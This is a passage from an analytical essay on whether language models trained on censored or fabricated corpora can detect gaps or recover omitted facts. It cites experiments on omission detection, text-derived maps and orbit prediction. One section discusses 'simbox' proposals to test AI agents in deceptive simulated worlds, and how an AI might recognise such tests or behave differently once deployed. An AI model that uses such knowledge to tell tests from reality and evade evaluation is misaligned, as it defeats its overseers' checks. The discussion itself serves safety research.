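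A curator who removes documents by topic is closer to the first kind of censor, and one who removes them by conclusion is closer to the second. If a corpus has few studies of a drug but includes them regardless of their results, a model can still learn roughly how well the drug works. If curators kept mainly the studies in which it worked, a model that doesn't correct for this selection will overestimate the drug's effect. In both cases, interpreting the text correctly requires information about the curators' criteria. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) likewise sets out to identify what knowledge is needed to reason from selected data.

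### Gaps as evidence

Defenders of the recovery position reply that a gap is evidence too. If a corpus covers a valley in detail except for one spring, when it has nothing, then representing whoever removed the text can help a model predict the rest. The convergence theorem supports this reply, since the process that generated the corpus includes the curator.

How much a gap reveals depends on how surprising it is. Suppose the valley's newspaper loses one weekly issue in a hundred to ordinary accidents, disasters happen in one week in a thousand, and censors destroy half the issues that follow a disaster. Noticing that an issue is missing then raises the probability that it followed a disaster from 0.1% to about 5%. A disaster is still improbable, and the gap doesn't show whether it was a dam failure or a fire.

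Language learners face the same problem. A child who never hears "she disappeared the rabbit" eventually concludes that English doesn't allow it. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why a learner might not hear a form: the language forbids it, there was no occasion to use it, or the speaker chose something else. It also reports earlier findings that learners draw stronger conclusions from a form's absence when they expected to hear it.

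The strength of the evidence is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let $q$ be the chance that an occasion calls for a statement, and $r$ the chance that the writer then makes it. Over $n$ independent occasions, the chance that nobody makes the statement is $(1-qr)^n$. If $qr$ is 0.01, this is 37% for a hundred occasions and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. When $r$ is tiny because people rarely write down the obvious, the statement's absence provides little information even over many occasions.

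A long silence could also mean that nothing happened, with no censor involved. A silence with a probability of one in 23,000 takes about 14.5 bits to encode. Adding a censor to the model could save most of those bits, but so could adding a quiet spring in the valley, which probably takes fewer bits to state. The silence is evidence for a censor over a quiet spring only when other text implies that there was something to report. A quiet spring would not explain a week in which the burial register lists 300 deaths and the newspaper, which normally reports every broken window, mentions none.

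The learner also needs some idea of what the complete text would have looked like. *Testing Convex Truncation* (2023) gives a method for detecting whether a standard bell curve has been cut down to an unknown convex region. The method checks whether the average has moved and, if it hasn't, whether the values lie closer to the centre than they should. It works because the uncut distribution is known in advance. Bareinboim and colleagues, who don't assume such knowledge, say that selection bias "can rarely be detected".

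Curators can disguise a gap by making gaps common. If they destroy a random half of the issues from every week and every town, an issue is no more likely to be missing after a disaster than at any other time. This also destroys a great deal of harmless text. They could instead fill the gap with fabricated reports, so that nothing appears to be missing.

### Whether language models notice omissions

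Several experiments test whether trained models notice that something is missing from text in their prompt. These experiments are indirect evidence about gaps in a training corpus, because a model never sees the documents surrounding such a gap side by side during training.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the easiest version of noticing what a text leaves out. The researchers gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which penalises both overlooking missing lines and listing intact ones. The best model averaged 71.2%, on a task that a simple program could do perfectly. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of deleting any, the three models they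 tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism these networks use to relate words to one another. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. Consistent with this, one model's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% when they marked each deletion with a placeholder. A curated corpus has no such markers. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which makes it less likely that a model would notice a careful curator's isolated cuts. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better on this task.

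Without the intact copy, the task is more like that of a reader facing a censored archive. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had models check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They measured how often a model rated a flawed note below an otherwise identical note without the flaw, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight setups, the scores were 0.79 to 0.94 for notes with added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for notes with a fact removed. These checks ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have lowered the scores.

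The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt with these steps flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes didn't produce usable detection. The improvement from listing facts fits the argument about expectation, since the list specifies what the note should contain. A model trained on a curated corpus would have to build such a list without a transcript.

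Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained somewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally. This favours the recovery position, because if complete removal is this hard in a single short document, it must be much harder across a corpus.

A reader who notices that something is absent must also decide what the absence means. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small models a question and a record that didn't contain the answer. The record had two versions, which listed the same facts. One was complete, such as a conference's official index of papers, so the right answer was "no". The other was partial, such as the top 20 results of a keyword search, so the right answer was "unknown".

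When only the type of source indicated how complete the record was, the models were right about complete records 82 to 100% of the time. They were right about partial records only 0 to 28% of the time, and otherwise concluded that what the record didn't mention didn't exist, as a censor would want readers to do. When the record stated its coverage and the prompt explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models answered both versions correctly in 95 to 100% of pairs. Like the reader of the harvest reports, they could allow for the selection once they knew the rule.

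## The case that a consistent fabricated corpus would go undetected

In the dam example, curators could fill the gap in the newspapers with forged issues that report an epidemic that spring, which would explain the 300 deaths in the burial register. If the forged issues agree with the register, the doctors' letters and everything else in the corpus, a text-only model has nothing left to check them against. On the coherent-fabrication position, the model therefore cannot distinguish such a corpus from a true one.

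### Coherence as a test of truth

The argument resembles an old objection to the coherence theory of truth, which holds that a statement is true if it fits a certain body of other statements, rather than the facts, as a correspondence theory requires. Russell objected in *What Is Truth?* that there may be more than one coherent body of beliefs, since "with sufficient imagination, a novelist might invent a past for the world" that fitted everything we know and was still wrong. He added in *The Analysis of Mind* that most people now accept that they must test beliefs by observation. A text-only model can't do this.

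The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* illustrates the objection with Jane Austen. "Jane Austen died in her bed" and "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" each fit a different set of statements. Choosing the larger or simpler set doesn't settle which statement is true, because the two sets could be equally large and simple. Defenders of the theory reply that truth means coherence with what people actually believe, and nobody believes the set in which Austen was hanged.

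That reply doesn't work for a text-only model, because the model learns what people believe from the same corpus. Curators could add sermons, school exams and newspaper columns whose authors all take the hanging for granted. The philosopher Ralph Walker similarly argued against the theory by pointing out that an arbitrary set of statements can include statements about what people believe.

In *The Coherence Theory of Truth: Russell's Worst Invention?*, Candlish and Damnjanovic doubt that any of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the view that Russell objected to. Even if they are right, the argument about models is unaffected, because it concerns what a learner can check and doesn't depend on any definition of truth.

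Coherence could still be a good test of truth without being infallible, as the philosopher Nicholas Rescher suggested. How good it is depends on where the falsehoods come from. Suppose true accounts of an event pass a strict consistency check 90% of the time, while accounts by mistaken witnesses pass 1% of the time. Passing then multiplies the odds that an account is true rather than mistaken by 90. But a forger can keep revising an account until it passes. If forged accounts always pass, passing slightly lowers the odds that an account is true rather than forged.

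### Exchanging France and Japan

Suppose a fabricator wants to train a model to switch the locations of France and Japan. The easiest method is to change only the sentences that say where the two countries are, so that they describe France as an island nation in East Asia and Japan as a republic between Spain and Germany.

A lot of other text would contradict this. Travel guides would still put Paris about 340 kilometres from London, 880 from Berlin and 1,050 from Madrid. Each distance places Paris on a circle around the other city, and the three circles meet only at Paris's real location. Tokyo is more than 8,000 kilometres from all three cities. Text about climate and trade would also contradict the change, since Japanese towns would still prepare for typhoons and French lorries would still reach German supermarkets overnight.

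Like the liar in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, the fabricator has to falsify one neighbouring fact after another. An ideal learner would keep the real map and treat the altered sentences as mistakes. If they all came from encyclopedias, it could save more bits by storing a rule that encyclopedias swap the two countries. It would then have stored both the real map and the fabricator's change to it.

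### When every relation changes to match

The fabricator could instead apply a single mapping throughout, as Krestnikov did, and swap every French name with its Japanese counterpart. In the travel guides, Tokyo would then be 340 kilometres from London, and typhoons would hit France. The distances, climates and trade figures would all agree with one another again.

The result is a renaming, and prediction alone gives no reason to prefer the original. Write $\pi(T)$ for the corpus $T$ with the names exchanged. Take any predictor $p$ of the original corpus, and build a predictor $q$ that undoes the exchange, consults $p$ and exchanges the names again. Then

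$$q(\pi(T)) = p(T),$$

so the two corpora have the same code length under their respective predictors. Describing the exchange would take a few bits, but a learner that starts with no opinion about which name belongs to which country doesn't need them.

A model trained on the renamed corpus would learn many true facts. It would learn that a country across the Channel from England makes champagne and once had an emperor who lost at Waterloo, but it would call that country Japan. This is hardly an error within the corpus, where "Japan" is the word for that country, but it becomes one when people outside use the model. For example, a tourist who writes that she has just landed in France would get advice about yen and earthquakes.

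Renaming is therefore a poor way to hide an event. If curators swapped the names of two countries throughout a corpus, it would still fully describe a massacre by one country's army, including the causes and victims. The model would give outsiders the wrong name for the culprit, which might satisfy some censors, but it would also attach the wrong name to everything else about that country.

The equation also assumes that names are arbitrary labels, but their spelling matters. In an alphabetical list of countries, France comes between Finland and Gabon, and Japan between Jamaica and Jordan. Swapping the two names with find-and-replace would produce "Finland, Japan, Gabon" and "Jamaica, France, Jordan". A reader who expects alphabetical order needs roughly 7.6 bits to pick out each unexpected name from about 190 countries. A rule that these two names trade places might take 30 bits to store,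 so after a few lists it would save more bits than it uses. A learner could then recover the swap, although it might store it only as a quirk of lists. To prevent this, the fabricator would have to sort every list again.

### A renamed world in practice

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) took 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and gave the people, places and organisations in them invented names, to separate models' reasoning from their memory of facts. Related names had to match. Vancouver became Metronis, so George Vancouver, the city's namesake, became Altheon Metronis. The researchers also shifted all dates by 39 years. A language model then wrote more than 6,000 linked pages about this world, and the researchers produced a parallel set with the real names.

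They had to avoid leaving clues to the real names. "Torioka" would be a bad new name for Tokyo, because it still sounds Japanese. A mountain 8,848 metres tall is recognisably Everest whatever its name, so they left out measurements. Their software renamed only words that begin with a capital letter, so it left "einsteinium" unchanged, which would have revealed the scientist the element is named after. They deleted the pages where this could happen.

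As a further check, Gu and colleagues told a model that each page described something real under a changed name, asked it to guess what, and removed every page it guessed correctly. This is a severe test, because the model already knew the real world and could compare the pages with it, which a model trained only on the renamed pages could not do.

After the renaming, models could no longer benefit from remembered facts, but they could still use the connections. Without any documents, six models scored around 20 out of 100 on questions with the real names and close to zero on the same questions with invented names. When the researchers supplied the relevant pages among some irrelevant ones, the models did about as well with the invented names as with the real ones, or better.

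### Inventing a different world

A fabricator who wants to change events and not just names has to invent a world with a different structure. Suppose France keeps its language, wine and kings but has always been in the Pacific. Somebody else must then have conquered England in 1066, and the trenches of the First World War must have run through another country. The English language is also evidence of the real history, because so many of its words came from French. The fabricator would have to invent another explanation for how those words entered English, or write the corpus in a different English.

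Renaming avoids this work because it keeps the real world's connections. Gu and colleagues started from a database they assumed to be consistent and changed none of its relations. Their human checkers examined a sample of 798 facts and found none that the pages contradicted. If somebody invented 161,000 facts from scratch, any of the about 13 billion pairs might conflict.

A simple calculation shows when the inventing comes to an end. Let $b$ be the average number of existing statements that each invented fact contradicts, and suppose that each contradiction requires one more invention. The expected total, including the original lie, is

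$$1 + b + b^2 + b^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-b} \quad \text{if } b < 1.$$

If $b$ is 0.8, one lie requires five inventions in all, and if $b$ is 0.95, it requires 20. If $b$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the fabricator may have to keep inventing until little connected text is left to contradict. An invented business trip might have a low $b$, but changing France's location surely has a high one.

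The easiest way to lower $b$ is to leave topics out. Suppose $b$ is 1.6 for a certain lie and the fabricator deletes half of the related topics. If that halves the number of contradictions, $b$ falls to 0.8, and five inventions are enough. A smaller corpus helps for the same reason. Detail raises $b$, because a fabricator whose corpus includes a century of harbour records has to rewrite them all, instead of the sentence or two needed if it says only that France traded with its neighbours.

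The fabricator can also leave some contradictions in place, since honest corpora contain errors, rumours and novels. Suppose 300 leftover passages conflict with the invented world, and treating each one as a mistake takes 2 bits, or 600 bits in total. If describing the real France and a forger would take 1,000 bits, the shortest description of the corpus is still the invented world with some mistakes in it. The explanation with a forger becomes shorter only with more than 500 such passages, assuming the real France would account for all of them.

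### What machine-written text changes

Language models have made writing a corpus cheap. Gu and colleagues paid $372 in language-model fees to build their dataset of about 1.5 million tokens, including $176 for writing the pages and $188 for checking that nobody could recognise them. If the fees rose in proportion to length, a corpus of 5.6 billion tokens, the size Sindlinger and colleagues used, would cost about $1.4 million, and a trillion tokens would cost about $250 million. A government or a large company could afford either. These estimates are for a renamed world, and a world whose facts somebody had to invent and reconcile would cost more.

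A model writing about a false world also uses what it learned about the real one. If it writes about Austria, it may mention Vienna unprompted. Gu and colleagues avoided this by having their model write the pages with invented names, then replacing those with the real names. A fabricator who wants pages about a Pacific France can't easily do the same, because the model has already learned facts about France. An invented name would hide which country the pages were about, but if they described a country that grows wine and had a revolution in 1789, the model could still give it a border with Germany.

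These slips are more likely than random errors to expose the forgery because they are all consistent with the same world, the real one. If the writing model includes one real detail by mistake in every thousand documents, half a million documents will contain 500 slips, which is the threshold in the example above. A larger forged corpus therefore gives an ideal learner more evidence of the forgery, unless the fabricator finds and removes the slips.

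A learner could also detect that a machine wrote the text. Suppose one program wrote every newspaper, diary and court record in the corpus from a single list of facts. The shortest description of the corpus might then be that program plus the list, and an ideal learner would discover that the thousands of supposed authors were one. It still wouldn't learn what had really happened, except through any real knowledge that had got into the text. A trained network is less likely to discover even the single author, particularly if it has never seen text by many independent writers.

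### Raising an AI in a closed world

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) proposed deceiving AI systems about their world as a safety measure. A "simbox" is a closed simulated world where developers would raise AI agents and see whether the agents treat others well once they become powerful. The test works only if the agents don't know it is a test. Cannell would therefore keep the real internet away from them and give them low-tech worlds, with magic in place of technology. They would have no words for computation or simulation. In his view, "the mind absorbs only the patterns of the world it observes".

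The simplest simbox would be a text game run by a language model. For more elaborate ones, human writers would describe a world with the help of language models, and software would fill in the cities, people and blades of grass when an agent came across them. Nobody would have to decide what is in a house that no agent enters. But each new detail would have to agree with everything the agents had already seen, and a language model that knows about computers might mention them in a world where they don't exist.

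Cannell expects the agents' beliefs to cause more trouble than gaps in the simulated environment. An agent that believed in divine judgement might behave well only to earn a reward, which would spoil the test. The designers would therefore have to write consistent religions and philosophies in which nobody rewards or punishes altruism after death.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* that the real world has features too hard to fake. It contains far more computing resources than an AI needs to run, while most simulated worlds are smaller than the AI inside them. The people in it also respond intelligently. If a superhuman AI made a clever trade on the stock market, a billion trades by intelligent people might follow within a day, and the developers would have to fake them all convincingly.

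*Blog post review* (2022), a mostly sympathetic assessment of Cannell's proposal, calls it far-fetched that an AI in a simbox could recognize a fake stock market. It argues that people can't tell a real market from a fake one until they have experience of real ones, and that the AI would have neither that experience nor enough computing power to model markets well enough to tell. This reply is strongest for a model trained on a fixed corpus, because the model can't make a trade and watch what happens, so the fabricators only need to produce market records that agree with one another.

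The review puts more emphasis on how much work a fabricated world would take. A small village might be enough to reveal a psychopathic AI, but testing how an AI treats outsiders would take a larger society. A world with few resources might make an AI less ambitious than it would be in reality, while in a world that seemed vast, it might try to build a planet-sized computer and find that it couldn't. Another open question in the review is how much fiction security-minded people would have to write to create many rich worlds safely.

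In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes (2022) favours simbox tests as an extra layer of protection. But he warns that because simbox agents have never heard of computation, unlike the AI that developers would release, a training method could produce good behaviour in the simbox and bad behaviour outside it. Cannell replied that people born in 2000 don't differ much in this respect from people born two thousand years earlier. Byrnes still considers the move to a world with computers dangerous and hard to test.

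Leaving connected topics out of the corpus also limits what a model can do. Cannell remarks that a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. He considers this limit a safety feature. But a censor who wants a capable model has to include modern science, history and engineering, and each of these adds text that might contradict a lie.

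### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

In June 2025 Elon Musk said that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". According to The Decoder, xAI would then retrain the model on the result, because Musk thought that models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage". Business Today (2025) reports that he also asked users to submit "divisive facts", by which he meant politically incorrect but true claims.

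Musk described the changes as corrections. Whether a change is a correction or a fabrication depends on what is true, and fabrications usually take more work to make consistent with the rest of the corpus. Suppose Grok decided that the recorded winner of an election had really lost. If the record is wrong, some of the surrounding text, such as local vote counts and officials' memoirs, probably fits the correction already. If the record is right, Grok would have to alter the counts, the memoirs, the court rulings and every later law that the winner signed. This difference in work is the most that the recovery position can claim against a fabricator with ample resources.

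Grok would also have learned what counts as an error mostly from the corpus Musk wanted it to correct. He had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and a model that did this would probably do it in the rewritten text too. Users' submissions, meanwhile, would be unlikely to form a consistent story, because users don't coordinate.

Changing a chatbot's instructions is a much easier way to change its answers than fabricating a corpus. The Decoder also reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's standing instructions to make it ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said it had not authorised it. Such an instruction takes a few words and doesn't change the training corpus, so the model can still contain the information that the operator wants it to withhold.

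## How much unstated structure of the world ordinary text carries

The recovery position is right only if ordinary text carries traces of facts that its writers did not set out to record. Geography is a good place to look for such traces, because the facts can be checked against any atlas and newspapers seldom explain where Chicago is.

### A map from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to locate 50 large American cities using only newspaper text. They took samples of 3 to 5 million words each from mid-1990s issues of the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times. They hypothesized that journalists mention nearby cities in similar contexts.

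The method has two steps, neither of which uses a map. Latent semantic analysis starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph, and reduces each word's row to 300 numbers. Words that appear alongside similar words get similar numbers, even if they never share a paragraph, so every pair of cities gets a similarity score. Multidimensional scaling then places the 50 cities on a flat surface so that those with similar numbers lie close together.

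The results correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Squared, these figures mean that the text accounts for between 8% and 28% of the variation in the cities' positions, depending on the newspaper. When students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average estimates correlated with the true longitudes at 0.81 and the true latitudes at 0.83, compared with 0.61 and 0.44 for the best newspapers.

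Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, so shared state names could have produced these maps. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion words of other text. The correlation was 0.32, so the format of newspapers can't be the whole explanation, but this simpler method used a corpus about 250,000 times larger. In the New York Times, the correlation was also higher for cities mentioned more often, at 0.59 for the seven most mentioned and 0.24 for the 33 least mentioned.

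The early correlations were weak partly because of the method, so they underestimated how much geographic information the newspapers carried. *Grounding the Ungrounded* (Recchia and Louwerse, 2014) repeated the experiment without the shortest documents, and the average correlation across the three newspapers rose to 0.66.

### Finding one missing city

Curators who wanted to hide where one city is would probably leave the locations of other cities in the corpus. Recchia and Louwerse tried something similar. They supplied the true coordinates of 1,283 American places, but not those of the 50 cities, and then placed each of the 50 by the company its name kept. To measure how strongly two names attract each other, they used pointwise mutual information:

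$$I(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The result is the number of bits a compressor saves in encoding one name when the other is given. Suppose "Memphis" and "Nashville" each make up one word in 100,000. If they were independent, they would occur together once in 10 billion chances. If they actually occur together once in 10 million, a thousand times as often, the saving is about 10 bits.

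For each hidden city, Recchia and Louwerse took the places with the highest scores, discarded any more than 600 miles from the centre of the group, and averaged the coordinates of the rest. The correlation between the estimated and true locations ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, depending on how many places they used. The method required about a terabyte of text, but the result suggests that deleting every statement of where Memphis is would do very little to hide its location.

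Deleting the location of every city would hide more. Louwerse and Zwaan point out that their method recovers only which cities are close together, so it can't distinguish the real map from its mirror image. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, add that it doesn't show which direction is latitude and which is longitude.

Curators could also keep place names apart. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2020) reports that traditional methods reproduce maps from text only if place names occur together directly. To block these methods, curators would have to remove or break up every passage that names two places, which would ruin much news, history and travel writing.

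### Middle-earth

Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, applied the same idea to Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. How often city names occurred together predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. They also asked people who had either read Tolkien's texts or memorised a map to locate the cities. The two groups gave very similar answers, although the estimates from word counts matched the readers' answers better than the map learners'.

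This supports the recovery position in one respect. Because Tolkien's characters travel on foot or on horseback, places that are close together on the map tend to be mentioned close together in the text. The layout got into the text as a by-product of telling the story, and a few novels by one author were enough to reveal it.

But it helps the coherent-fabrication position more. The procedure works the same way for Rivendell as for Nashville, and neither the counts nor the resulting map shows that one of these places is invented. A learner trained only on Tolkien would recover the geography of Middle-earth and have no reason to doubt it. Journalists keep their geography consistent without trying because the events they report happen in real places, whereas Tolkien had to do it deliberately. If his cities had changed position from chapter to chapter, the counts would have produced a blurred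 map. A clear map is therefore evidence that something kept the places fixed while people wrote about them, but that could be either the Earth or a careful novelist.

### Coordinates inside language models

Researchers later looked for the same information inside neural networks. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard compared the distances between models' representations of cities with the real distances. They found limited geographic information, with the most in larger models. That year, Abdou, Søgaard and others also found that text-trained models' representations of colour words partly match how people perceive the colours.

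Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the name of each place through the model and recorded its activations $a_1, \dots, a_d$, the numbers that the network computes at a given layer. They then looked for fixed weights that turn those numbers into a coordinate:

$$\text{latitude} \approx w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_d a_d$$

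A formula of this kind is called a linear probe. The researchers fitted probes for latitude, longitude and dates, and recovered a world map from the activations. *More than Correlation* (2023) did something similar with two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and presented its success as evidence that language models spontaneously learn a spatial model of the world.

This conclusion is too strong. Researchers fit a probe's weights using the true coordinates of many places, so the probe is trained on labels that the language model never had. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it.

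*World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes the objection more concrete by probing static word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers, one per word, that older software derives from which words occur near each other. These vectors contain nothing anybody would call a model of the world, yet they also encode latitude and longitude. The names of places farther south have vectors closer to those of words such as "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue". For many single words, a place name's closeness to the word correlates with the place's coordinates, at up to 0.45, although none of these words states a coordinate.

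This favours the recovery position, because it means that even crude statistics reflect where places are, though it will disappoint anyone who hoped that probes had found an inner map. Words like "dengue" could also resolve the mirror-image problem, since tropical diseases help show which end of a map is nearer the equator.

### What people leave unsaid

Text can carry a fact and still misstate how common something is. Louwerse and Zwaan found that the number of times the New York Times named a city correlated with its population at 0.84, but New York, which is far ahead on both counts, pulls that figure up. Their counts for individual cities look much less orderly:

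| City | Population | Mentions in the New York Times sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2,783,726 | 856 |
| San Jose | 782,248 | 70 |
| Boston | 574,283 | 1,679 |
| El Paso | 515,342 | 14 |
| Las Vegas | 258,295 | 209 |

Boston had only about a tenth more people than El Paso, but the newspaper mentioned it 120 times as often. Estimating population from mentions would make Boston twice as large as Chicago. The students in Memphis may have made the same kind of mistake. Their average estimate for Las Vegas was 1.5 million people, nearly six times the real figure. Across all 50 cities, their estimates correlated more closely with newspaper mentions (0.67 to 0.69) than with actual populations (0.51).

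The distortion is worse for things that everybody knows. People rarely write that a sheep is white, because their readers assume it, but they do mention a black one. Researchers call this reporting bias. Suppose a country has 99 white sheep for every black one, and that writers mention the colour of a white sheep once in a thousand times and of a black sheep once in ten. Then

$$\text{odds of white in the text} = 99 \times \frac{0.001}{0.1} \approx 1,$$

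so "white sheep" and "black sheep" occur about equally often, and a learner that only counted phrases would think half of all sheep were black.

As with the harvest reports, a reader who knows how often writers mention each colour can correct for this reporting bias. A text-only model has some chance of inferring those rates, because writers tend to mention only the unusual in so many subjects that a model could learn the habit elsewhere. For example, texts specify that a leg is wooden far more often than that it is flesh. Text also conveys the colour indirectly, as when a poet implies that sheep are white by comparing small clouds to them. Reporting bias is therefore a serious problem for counting mentions, but it doesn't remove the fact from the text.

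### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A model may not learn a law even if its corpus contains plentiful traces of it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated planetary orbits, each from a different solar system. On solar systems outside the training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

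Newton's law gives the force that produces these orbits. For a planet of mass $m$ at a distance $r$ from a sun of mass $M$, it is

$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}.$$

To find out whether the model had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output forces. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then repeated the training on thousands of solar systems and had software search for the formula that best described the model's answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different nonsensical formulas, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law of gravitation all five times.

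Vafa and colleagues allowed for the possibility that some of this failure might have been unavoidable. A planet's mass cancels out of its acceleration, $F/m$, so a heavy planet follows practically the same path round a sun as a light one. No learner can infer the planet's mass from that path alone, which is the information limit again. In the search for formulas, they therefore revealed the force at two points in each test system, which gives a learner a way to work out the effect of the masses. They also ran a version in which two bodies of similar mass orbit each other, so that both masses affect the motion. The formula was still wrong, with a force that shrank exponentially with distance.

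They also tested three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) whose training data must have included Newton's law many times. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The test was small, with five solar systems and models from 2025, but it suggests that a model can fail to apply a law stated many times in its corpus when the prompt doesn't mention that law.

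Another of their experiments indicates what models may learn instead. They trained networks on transcripts of the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently had exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. The networks had kept the details that affect what comes next and lost others. Similarly, in the dam example, the simplest useful description was that many people had died, with no mention of the cause.

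*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that symbol 3,000 lies next to symbol 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned the order of the symbols, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate a force.

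They therefore fed in positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well, and with only the last two, the reverse was true. Their test was easier than the original, because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass and the force on it depended only on its position.

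The reply is a stronger defence of transformers than of the recovery position. The network that saw 100 positions predicted better than the other, and it had learned Kepler's ellipses, not Newton's forces. Ellipses are an excellent compression of a corpus that contains only single planets orbiting a sun. Newton's law would save more bits only if the corpus also included things ellipses don't describe, such as tides, falling apples and comets that pass close to Jupiter. Liu and colleagues got the network to represent forces by restricting what it could see, which they could do because they already knew the law they were looking for. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues note that an earlier project recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data after its researchers had built his laws of motion into the network.

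Vafa told MIT that his team was asking only whether models had moved from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they could. A corpus of human writing is also much more varied than a list of orbits, so learning a deeper law has more chances to improve a model's predictions.

### Dense and sparse traces

Text contains a lot of evidence about places because facts about places constrain one another. Fifty cities have 100 coordinates in total but form 1,225 pairs, and how often each pair is mentioned together is further evidence about those coordinates. Because cities don't move, each year's newspapers add to that evidence.

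Text also carries unstated information about dates. A letter that mentions a telegram, a reigning queen and the price of bread fits only a few decades, and moving one well-connected event by a century would make it inconsistent with hundreds of others. Common physical relations may leave the most traces. Writers rarely state that water runs downhill or that a piano is heavier than a violin, but accounts of floods, mills, drains and house moves all depend on such facts.

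The more consequences an event has, the more traces it leaves. The burst dam affected bridges, building codes and hundreds of families. If two ministers quarrelled on a train and made up before it arrived, the only trace might be an entry in one of their diaries, and a curator could remove all evidence of the quarrel by deleting that entry.

Private records and arbitrary details are the easiest to remove completely. A seven-digit telephone number takes about 23 bits to write down, and knowing it makes almost nothing else in the corpus easier to predict. The same is true of a password, a bank account number or the name of a childhood pet. Once curators delete every copy of such a detail, a model can only guess it.

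Because of reporting bias, the facts people state most often aren't necessarily the ones that leave the most traces in other text. A politician's affair may fill thousands of articles but change little else, so deleting those articles could hide it well. Almost nobody writes that sheep are white, and deleting every such statement would hardly affect what the corpus implies about sheep. Technical knowledge often includes both kinds of fact. The principles behind a manufacturing process leave traces throughout chemistry textbooks, but the exact temperature that works best in one factory may be nearly as hard to infer from other text as a telephone number.

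## Whether trained models join scattered hints into an omitted fact

Researchers who extracted a map from newspapers had to choose the statistics and run the calculation themselves. Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and their colleagues designed *Connecting the Dots* to test whether a model can combine traces by itself during training. They had in mind a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact about pathogens but keeps descriptions of standard laboratory procedures, from which a model might work the fact out.

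The researchers finetuned two already trained OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on a smaller set of documents rather than removing anything from a real corpus. Each document held a little evidence about a hidden fact, but none stated it. The researchers then asked the models about that fact without showing them any of the documents or letting them write out their reasoning.

### Five cities without names

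In the main task, the hidden facts were the identities of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each had a code name such as "City 50337". The 25,225 training examples gave distances and compass directions, nearly all of them between one of these cities and a known one. A typical example put Santiago 11,800 kilometres from City 50337. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so a model couldn't identify Paris just by noticing that the nearest ones were French.

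Each distance gives one equation with two unknowns, the hidden city's latitude $\phi$ and longitude $\lambda$. On a globe of radius $R$, a known city at $\phi_i, \lambda_i$ that lies $d_i$ away gives

$$\cos\frac{d_i}{R} = \sin\phi \sin\phi_i + \cos\phi \cos\phi_i \cos(\lambda - \lambda_i).$$

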